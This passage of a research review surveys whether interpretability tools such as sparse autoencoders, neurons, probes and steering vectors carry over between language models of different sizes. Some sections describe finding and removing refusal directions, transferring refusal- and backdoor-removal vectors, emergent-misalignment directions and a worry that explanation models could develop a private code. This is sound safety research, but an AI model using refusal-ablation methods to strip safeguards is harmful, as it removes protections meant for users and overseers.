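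A similarity score also cannot establish what a shared direction represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) relates this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If an internal state responds both to true statements and to widely believed ones, correlations alone may not show which it represents. Two models could share such a direction exactly, and a probe along it could transfer perfectly between them, but the probe could still fail in both models on a true statement that few people believe.

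A low score is not conclusive either. The stretched toy model lost half its nearest neighbours, but the probe still worked. Koepke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which networks remained functionally compatible even though their representations were misaligned. To find out whether a lie probe or a refusal vector works in a second model, researchers have to test it there, on lies or refusals.

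## Whether different models learn the same features

Two models can have a high similarity score without sharing a particular feature, such as one for deception. To compare individual features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and try to match the features the two SAEs find. The number of matches depends on how similar the models are and on how consistently SAEs trained on the same model find the same features.

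### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list f of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies the direction of each active feature by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. In the common TopK design, the encoder keeps only the k largest strengths:

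f = TopK(ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + c))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b and c to lower the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖². Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Older SAEs are trained with a penalty on the total strength of the active features instead of a fixed k.

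Suppose a dictionary for the toy model contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the last of which is the refusal direction. If the offsets are zero and the encoder projects onto each direction, the feature strengths for the activation (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the refusal feature stays active, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs the activation exactly. Without that feature, the best reconstruction would be (0, 4), with an error of 9/25, or 0.36. When the number of active features is limited, a dictionary therefore has lower error if it contains the directions the model often uses.

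Because of superposition, dictionaries usually have many more features than the residual stream has dimensions. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers often have another language model read the passages that most activate that feature and write a description.

### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

Anthropic (2023) first applied the method to a one-layer network with 512 neurons. Single neurons had seemed a poor unit of study because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The experiment produced features that were easier to interpret than the neurons and could steer the network's output. It did not show whether the method would work on a model that people used in practice.

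In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the results. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code and sycophantic praise. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images. When Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its normal maximum, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

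However, the dictionary covered only one middle layer, and Anthropic's researchers thought a complete set of features would be orders of magnitude larger. Outsiders could not check the work on Claude, so Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce it on Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context, and similar features were hard to tell apart. These results are little evidence about Claude unless separately trained models learn the same features, an assumption called universality.

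Goodfire used its SAE for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking to turn features up or down while the model was writing out its reasoning. This shows that the method can be run at that size and finds some features that affect behaviour. Goodfire presented selected examples but did not report reconstruction error or the share of features that were interpretable. Neither the Claude work nor the Kimi work tested whether the features match those of a smaller model.

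### Matching features in Gemma 2

Researchers can compare two dictionaries for the same model by the cosines between feature directions. The coordinates of two different models have no common meaning, so researchers instead run both models on the same text and correlate the feature strengths. If a feature in one model has strengths of 0, 0, 3 and 5 on four words, and a feature in the other has strengths of 0, 0, 6 and 10 on the same words, their correlation is 1 whatever their directions are.

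*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Lan and colleagues made similar comparisons in 2024, but only between models of similar size. After pairing the features, Son and colleagues compared how the features' directions were arranged in the two models. They used SVCCA, a form of canonical correlation analysis that first discards weak directions of variation. The score peaked at 0.73, for layer 14 of the small model and layer 19 of the large one. In early layers it was about 0.35, and randomly paired features scored below 0.04.

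RSA, which compares distances, peaked at only 0.22. The gap makes sense because SVCCA ignores stretching of one space relative to the other, while RSA does not. Many features therefore seem to correspond through a linear map, although the distances between them differ. This gives some support to using such a map to transfer tools between the models. It does not support Son and colleagues' suggestion that tools built on the 2B model could be used unchanged on the 9B model, whose residual stream has a different width.

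The scores also do not measure how many features the models share, because one-to-one matching assigns every feature in the smaller dictionary a partner, however poor. In the middle layers, the average correlation between partners was about 0.6. Agreement also varied by topic, from 0.63 for features for words about nature and people to 0.03 for those for countries and people, which was lower than the score for shuffled pairs. But the two tests used different layers of the larger model, so topic may not be the only reason for the difference.

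### One dictionary for four models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) trained one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3), rather than matching separate dictionaries afterwards. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as number 500, is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. During training, the active features are selected using feature strengths from all four models, scaled so that a model with large activations cannot dominate the selection. About half of the time, the selection instead uses one randomly chosen model, so that the SAE also works when only one model is available.

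The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as a separate SAE for each model. When the 128 active features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were common to all four. Feature descriptions also carried over well between models, but only about a tenth of the features received a clear description, a share similar to that for separate SAEs.

Some of this agreement comes from training, which rewards features that can reconstruct the activations of all four models. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and attached new models by training only an encoder and decoder for each. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different company, did as well with the frozen dictionary as with its own SAE, and Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture, reached 97% of that level. The new encoder still learns to select the same features as the original models,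 but it could not do so if the new model lacked the relevant information.

The features' effects were less similar across models. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature's effect on a model's output, and these scores had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. A feature can therefore respond to the same texts in two models but contribute differently to their answers. The researchers have not tried the method on larger models. OpenAI found persona features in GPT-4o, and Vetter and colleagues later found them in open models, which is more direct evidence that some features recur in models of very different sizes. But both groups were looking for particular features and did not measure how much of the models' feature dictionaries matched.

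### Different dictionaries from the same model

A mismatch between two models' dictionaries could come from the models or from the SAEs. To isolate the effect of the SAEs, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched features across each pair to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

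Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while two dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder's dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so any one dictionary probably misses meaningful features.

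Dictionary size, rather than model size, could explain why features were less stable in Llama than in Pythia. The Llama dictionaries were four times larger, and within the Pythia model, larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. The type of SAE also matters. Earlier researchers found that over 90% of features matched in GPT-2, using smaller dictionaries and the older penalty method.

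These figures provide a baseline for comparisons between models. Suppose that 25% of a small model's features have a close match in a large model. If two SAEs trained on the large model share only 30% of their features, most of the mismatch could come from the SAEs. A fair test would train several SAEs with different seeds on each model and match features across all of them by the correlation of their activations. If features matched about as often between models as between seeds, there would be little evidence that the models differ.

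A shared seed can also create false agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. This could make features in neighbouring layers look more alike than they are. The effect on a comparison of the 2B and 9B models is less clear, because their SAEs have different dimensions and so cannot start from identical weights.

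### Stable subspaces, crowding and more data

Part of the instability may be harmless. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that do reappear. Suppose some activations vary evenly along four perpendicular axes. One dictionary could have features along those axes and their opposites. Another could use (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and their opposites. With k = 4, both can rebuild every activation exactly, but no feature in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any feature in the other. The 0.7 rule would therefore find no shared features, even though both dictionaries describe the same four-dimensional space.

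In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to identify stable features without training several SAEs. Their best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to their expectations, crowded features were more likely than isolated ones to reappear in other runs. Crowding alone predicted reappearance with an AUROC of 0.816, and adding five other simple statistics raised this to 0.869. Perhaps important concepts produce several related features in every run, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

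The predictor transferred well from Pythia 70M to Pythia 410M, with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.831 for one trained on the larger model. But both models are tiny, and the SAE setting k mattered far more than model size. In Pythia 70M, 64% of features were stable across three seeds when k was 64, but only 3% were when k was 256. Most features at k = 256 were almost never active, but even among the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

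More training data makes features more reproducible, although it soon stops improving reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on different amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B and compared each dictionary with one trained on 500 million tokens:

| Training tokens | Features with a consistent partner | Features that also have cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
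| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column counts features that get the same partner whether they are matched by encoder or decoder weights. Even these partners can be unrelated in meaning. In another comparison from the same model, a feature for medical topics was consistently matched with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code. By contrast, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a second run would find the same features. None of these three teams trained SAEs on a model with more than about 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown how reproducible the features from Claude 3 Sonnet or Kimi K2 Thinking are.

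### The return to neurons

Researchers can avoid the SAE's seed dependence by studying neurons, which already exist in the model. Neurons are the hidden units in the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early.

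In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive activations and its negative activations. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These estimates come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Cammarata also reinterprets the famous cat-and-car neuron as a detector for a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

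The essay's most systematic evidence on model size comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. A small version might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If language models behave similarly, one neuron in a small model would correspond to several in a large one, much as one refusal direction might split into several. Cammarata reports similar results for language models up to Kimi K3, but the 90% estimate covers only Qwen3-32B.

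A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons used for each token, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy.

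The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then tested whether this sparsity depends on size. They used 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
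| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to fully account for one prediction fell from 37.9% in the smaller model to 21.5% in the larger one. The larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed grew about twentyfold. inneratom-ai also found that much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons in two mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether 90% of neurons have one main function.

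In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but it makes the word "John" more likely in both. Judged by what they add, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This result does not show whether the rate changes with model size.

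Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are also useful in practice. In open models, selected neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Some researchers remain sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to newsroomamerica.com (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since knowing what each neuron detects does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. It also does not show that different models learn the same features, because two models could each have easily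 interpreted neurons for different sets of concepts.

### Models built to be interpretable

A model's designers can also decide in advance what its features should be. Guide Labs, a company that sells models of this kind, did so with Steerling-8B. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with a fixed list of more than 33,000 concepts. They then placed a concept module between the transformer and the layer that chooses words. It splits the final activation into three parts:

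h = k + u + ε

Here k is a sum of directions for the listed concepts, u is a sum of directions for other concepts that the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the score of each possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They measured four properties of the module, and all four improved with scale. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of size and data. Models with more parameters detected concepts more accurately and kept k and u more distinct. More training data brought the learned directions closer to the concepts' human labels. For a property m, a model with P parameters and D training tokens should score

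m = e ± (A P^(−α) + B D^(−β))

where e is the value that the property approaches as both grow. The researchers also fitted a simpler law that uses only total computing power, then used both laws to predict the properties of Steerling-8B from smaller models:

| Property | Better if | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from size and data | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting listed concepts | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
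| Overlap between k and u | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Share of the prediction from k and u | Higher | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match with human labels, from 1 to 5 | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the predictions were close under either law. The overlap between k and u was better than the simpler law predicted, but much worse than the law based on size and data predicted. Guide Labs presents this result as better than predicted, although the second law had fitted the smaller models better. The third row counts concepts that the model learned on its own, which have no human label, so a high share does not mean that people can understand most of the prediction.

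The fixed list makes small and large models easy to compare, since concept 500 has the same label in both. Ordinary models have no such list and no training objective that keeps their concepts separate, so these scaling laws do not predict whether their features become clearer or more alike as the models grow. The largest model in the study also has only 8 billion parameters.

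## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

The most direct way to test whether a direction in one model has a counterpart in another is to transfer it and see whether it still works. Researchers run both models on the same prompts and fit a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They then use the map to transfer a probe or steering vector and compare it with one built in the second model. Unlike a similarity score, this comparison evaluates a specific probe or vector.

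### Fitting a map and measuring recovery

The source is the model that supplies the tool, and the target is the one that receives it. If x and y are their activations on the same prompt, the map is

y ≈ xW + b

Researchers usually find W with ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty, λ‖W‖², that keeps the entries of W small. The prompts need no labels. If the tool is a difference in means, δ, the offset b cancels and the carried tool is δW.

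Recovery is the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

Here E₀ is the result with no tool, and E_native is the result with the target's own tool. For example, Armstrong and colleagues measured how often ten target models refused harmless requests. At a steering strength of 0.4, the average refusal rate was 2% without steering, 66% with each target's own refusal direction and 45% with directions carried through a map fitted on ordinary questions. These averages give a recovery of (45 − 2)/(66 − 2), or 67%.

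The figure depends on the steering strength. With a better map, the same calculation gives 104% at a strength of 0.2 and 90% at 1.2. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found that a related ratio, which compares a vector's effect on a model working as an agent with its effect in chat, varied much more with strength. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. For their main results, Armstrong and colleagues use the lowest strength at which the target model's own direction makes it refuse at least half of the harmless requests.

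### First attempts in 2025

The linear representation transferability hypothesis holds that an approximately linear map exists between the activations of any two models that share training data and a tokenizer, the scheme that splits text into tokens. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that the data determine a universal set of features and that each model stores a linear projection of those features. If two models use the same features with the same strengths, the activations of one should be approximately a linear function of the other's.

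In tests on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, a vector that stops refusals, taken from either model and applied to the other, had about the same effect as the target model's own vector. However, the result at each steering strength was an average over only 15 replies. On multiple-choice questions, vectors from the 2B model also shifted the 9B model's answers much as its own vectors did.

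Their evidence from sparse autoencoders is weaker. They predicted the 2B model's dictionary from the 9B model's and considered the error of about 114 small. But if all 16,384 directions in the dictionary have length 1, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a norm of 128, so the fit left 79% of its squared length unexplained. A fit to unrelated directions would leave about 78% unexplained, because 3,584 predictors fitted to 16,384 rows explain about 22% by chance.

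Model stitching is a harder test. The first layers of one model process the text, a map converts the result, and the later layers of another model finish the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tried this on three pairs of models and measured prediction loss, where lower is better:

| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller, then larger | Larger, then smaller |
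|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every combination predicted text worse than the smaller model alone, though GPT-2 small followed by medium came very close. A linear map therefore preserves much, but not all, of the information needed to predict text.

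Probes from the smaller Pythia model were about as accurate on the larger model as the larger model's own probes. Carried steering vectors worked well for making the Gemma models reply in some languages but failed for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Carried sparse autoencoders needed more training before they worked well, partly because a dictionary from a narrower model cannot cover all the dimensions of a wider one.

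In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. That would fit the prediction that one direction in a small model splits into several in a large one.

Two other teams carried steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that one linear map could serve several concepts. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour. But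 that paper mainly used nonlinear maps, and Bello and colleagues note that its results with linear maps were mixed or negative. It was unclear why linear maps sometimes failed.

### Three tools in 11 models

In November 2026, Armstrong and colleagues published the broadest test so far, with 11 models of 1 to 72 billion parameters from five families, which gives 110 ordered source-target pairs. For each pair, they fitted a map on 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. They then used the map to carry three tools from source to target: a refusal direction, a correctness direction for choosing among answers, and a probe that distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones.

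They left out targets whose own tool had too little effect to recover. Refusal, for example, has 100 pairs because Mistral-7B rarely refused even harmful requests. The table gives average recovery for refusal and the two question sets. For sentiment, it gives plain accuracy, and the targets' own probes scored 89.5%.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
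|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions plus the tool's kind of prompt | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to recover 102% of refusal steering. Of 500 runs with different random draws of these prompts, 97% recovered at least 80% of the steering, and the worst recovered 44%. Random directions, including ones sent through the map, recovered at most 1% and did no better than guessing on sentiment.

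In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to name three jobs in computer programming while they steered it with a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Llama still listed the jobs when the map between the two models was fitted only on ordinary questions. After harmful and harmless prompts were added to the fitting data, it answered, "I can't help with that information", exactly as it did when steered with its own refusal direction.

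The difference in size between source and target models hardly mattered for refusal. Steering Llama 3.1 70B with a vector from Llama 3.2 1B gave a recovery of 101%, and transfer in the opposite direction gave 96%. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across model families.

On ARC-Challenge, however, the two smallest models did poorly as sources. They recovered between −25% and 89%, depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters recovered 86% or more. The two smallest models had gained little or nothing on that test from their own correctness directions, and a small model cannot supply a good probe or steering vector for something it represents poorly.

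Removing refusal was also harder than adding it. Removing a single carried direction at every layer recovered 71% of the native effect with the ordinary map and 82% with the extra prompts. A direction from one layer may fit the others badly. Using a separate map and direction for each layer recovered 101% of the effect of the target's own layer-by-layer directions.

### Why the choice of prompts matters

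A map can be accurate only for the kinds of variation in its training prompts. Suppose the target is the rotated copy of the toy model, and researchers fit the map on only the two harmless requests, (0, 1) and (2, 1). Only the first coordinate varies between them, so the map rotates that coordinate correctly and sends the second to zero. It therefore sends the refusal difference (3, 4) to (0, 3) instead of (−4, 3), an error of 53 degrees. Adding one harmful request to the training prompts fixes this, because its second coordinate is different.

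Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score. Let X be the table of source activations on the map's training prompts, with each column's average subtracted, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

Multiplying a probe or steering vector by S keeps its components in directions where the training activations vary strongly and shrinks the rest. The score is near 1 if the prompts produce strong variation along the probe or steering vector, and 0 if they produce none.

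Now suppose that the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, y = xA + b, plus noise that averages zero. The target's own tool is then δA on average, and the carried one is δSA. The difference between them is

δA − δSA = δ(I − S)A

This contains only the part of the tool that the prompts fail to cover. The angle θ between the two tools satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

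where ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any vector of length 1. In the toy example, c is 0.6 and κ is 1, since a rotation stretches nothing. The limit is therefore 0.8, which is exactly the sine of 53 degrees.

The average coverage score for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the full set of extra prompts. Runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. The kind of activation matters as well as the topic. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, yet recovery on ARC was only 16%, because the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer and the map's training data had only questions.

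Poor coverage also explains why earlier maps failed outside their own domain. A map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variation in target activations on new prompts from that domain, but on the other domains it did worse than predicting the average activation. A map fitted on all nine domains did about as well in each domain as the map fitted on that domain alone.

The proof assumes that the two models correspond linearly, so it cannot establish that they do. The experiments support the assumption for these 11 models, since nonlinear maps predicted activations only slightly better than linear ones.

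The extra prompts could also explain the 102% without a shared mechanism. They give the map examples of how the target's activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. Any source whose activations separate the two could then yield something close to the target's refusal direction, even if the source does not use that separation to refuse. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction built inside the target from the same number of sorted prompts recovered 97%, almost as much as the carried one. They interpret the transfer as evidence of a shared mechanism, but it may show only that both models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The 54% is better evidence that the models' refusal directions already corresponded, because it came from a map fitted without the extra prompts.

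This objection is weaker for the other two tools. On ARC, the strongest direction of variation in the target's own unlabelled activations was worse than using no tool, so the correctness information must have come from the source. The carried ARC direction helped about as much as 25 labelled questions in the target. The carried sentiment probe, with ten unlabelled reviews added to the map, was 9 points more accurate than a probe trained on ten labelled reviews in the target.

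### Weak results in small models

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) tried to carry a misalignment direction between four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, the models often put code in their answers to questions unrelated to programming. Subtracting a model's own misalignment direction reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting a direction carried from another model reduced it by 13 to 46 in 6 of 12 pairs. But random or perpendicular vectors of the same length had comparable effects, so the reductions were not specific to the carried direction.

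When Syed tested directions within a single model, random vectors had almost no effect in most cases. They may have worked between models because they were too long. Syed gave them the same length as the carried vector but did not first scale the carried vector to the length of the target model's own, so any of these vectors could have been large enough to disrupt the trained behaviour. The carried direction could also have been inaccurate, since Syed fitted the maps on only 115 prompts and only on aligned activations. Neither explanation has been tested, so misalignment directions might still correspond across these models. Without the random vectors for comparison, the result would have looked like a clear success.

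Agarwal reported in 2026 that steering across architectures worked for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and got worse below that size. Armstrong and colleagues found no such drop for refusal. Their two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102%. Refusal may be easier to carry between models than most concepts.

Agarwal's measure of success may also affect the results. Pinto notes that the study uses a win rate at a chosen steering strength, and a comparison at one strength can come out differently at another. Some small models might therefore seem harder to steer only because the chosen strength suited them less well.

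### Probes carry better than steering vectors

Reading a concept and changing it may require different directions, even within one model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a family of directions,

w = (Σ + γI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length one

where Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. When γ is large, w is close to the difference in means. When γ is smaller, w turns away from directions in which examples of the same class differ widely, which makes it a better classifier.

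For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means. Steering with the truthfulness probe changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference in means, with equal side effects on ordinary text.

Steering vectors and probes also need different rules for transfer between models. Suppose the target is the stretched toy model, whose first coordinate is ten times as large. To steer it, the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8) must become (6, 0.8), because a vector added to the activations must be stretched as they are. To work as a probe, the direction must become (0.06, 0.8), so that a stretched activation gets the same score as the original. In general, researchers apply the source-to-target map to a steering vector and the transpose of the target-to-source map to a probe.

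With maps fitted on neutral text, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance AUROC. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that probes carry over better, but the comparisons involve only three models, and nine of the 12 were inconclusive by Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria. Small losses are also hard to see when AUROC is near its maximum. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC to a measure of how far apart the classes are, probes still kept the larger share in nine comparisons.

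Part of the loss in steering may come from poor coverage of the relevant topics in the maps' training data. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Adding such texts to the training data nearly doubled the recovery of refusal steering in the larger study, but Sadeghi and Becker did not try this.

### Size and access

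None of these results reaches frontier scale, since the largest target model has 72 billion parameters. Armstrong and colleagues transferred only single directions, so it is unknown whether sparse autoencoder features would transfer as well at these sizes. Bello and colleagues had asked whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. The successful transfer from Llama 3.2 1B covers a seventyfold gap, but Kimi K3 is 2,800 times larger than a 1-billion-parameter model.

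Fitting a map also requires the target model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely share. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) places directions from different models in one shared set of coordinates, but its method also needs activations from every model involved. Anyone with access to the large model's activations could build its refusal direction directly.

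Carrying over a probe or steering vector would be most useful for behaviour that is hard to label in the large model, such as deliberate lying. According to the coverage result, fitting the map would require prompts that produce the relevant activations in both models. Researchers could compute the coverage score from the small model alone, but a high score would not guarantee that the large model represents its own lies in a corresponding way.

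## What has been seen inside the largest models

Most published evidence on models larger than those in the transfer experiments comes from companies studying their own models, especially from Anthropic's work on Claude. Some researchers have the impression that several newer methods give cleaner results on Claude than on models with 27 or 70 billion parameters. If so, work on small models could make interpretability look harder than it is.

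### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one for each of three Claude models: Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. An NLA starts as two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and outputs a guess ĥ at the original activation. Training rewards explanations that lead to good guesses, and the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

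FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective does not require the text to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage that, the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

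Explanations can also guide steering. After Opus 4.6 read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the explanation suggested that the model planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference. The rhyme changed as intended about half of the time. Replacing the activation outright had no effect in Opus 4.6 but consistently changed the rhyme in Haiku 3.5. Model size may not explain this difference, because in Haiku the researchers used a layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan.

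One finding has strong independent support from the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

The explanations often include false details about the text, and further training did not reduce the rate. General themes are more reliable than specifics, and statements that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that do not. The researchers could establish this only for statements about the text, because they could not check statements about the model's reasoning.

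*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a version that is easier to verify. Its system writes example texts that should strongly activate a given direction, and anyone with the original model can run the texts through it to measure whether they do. On Qwen3.6-27B, these texts matched new activations better than an NLA's output did.

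### Recognising a test

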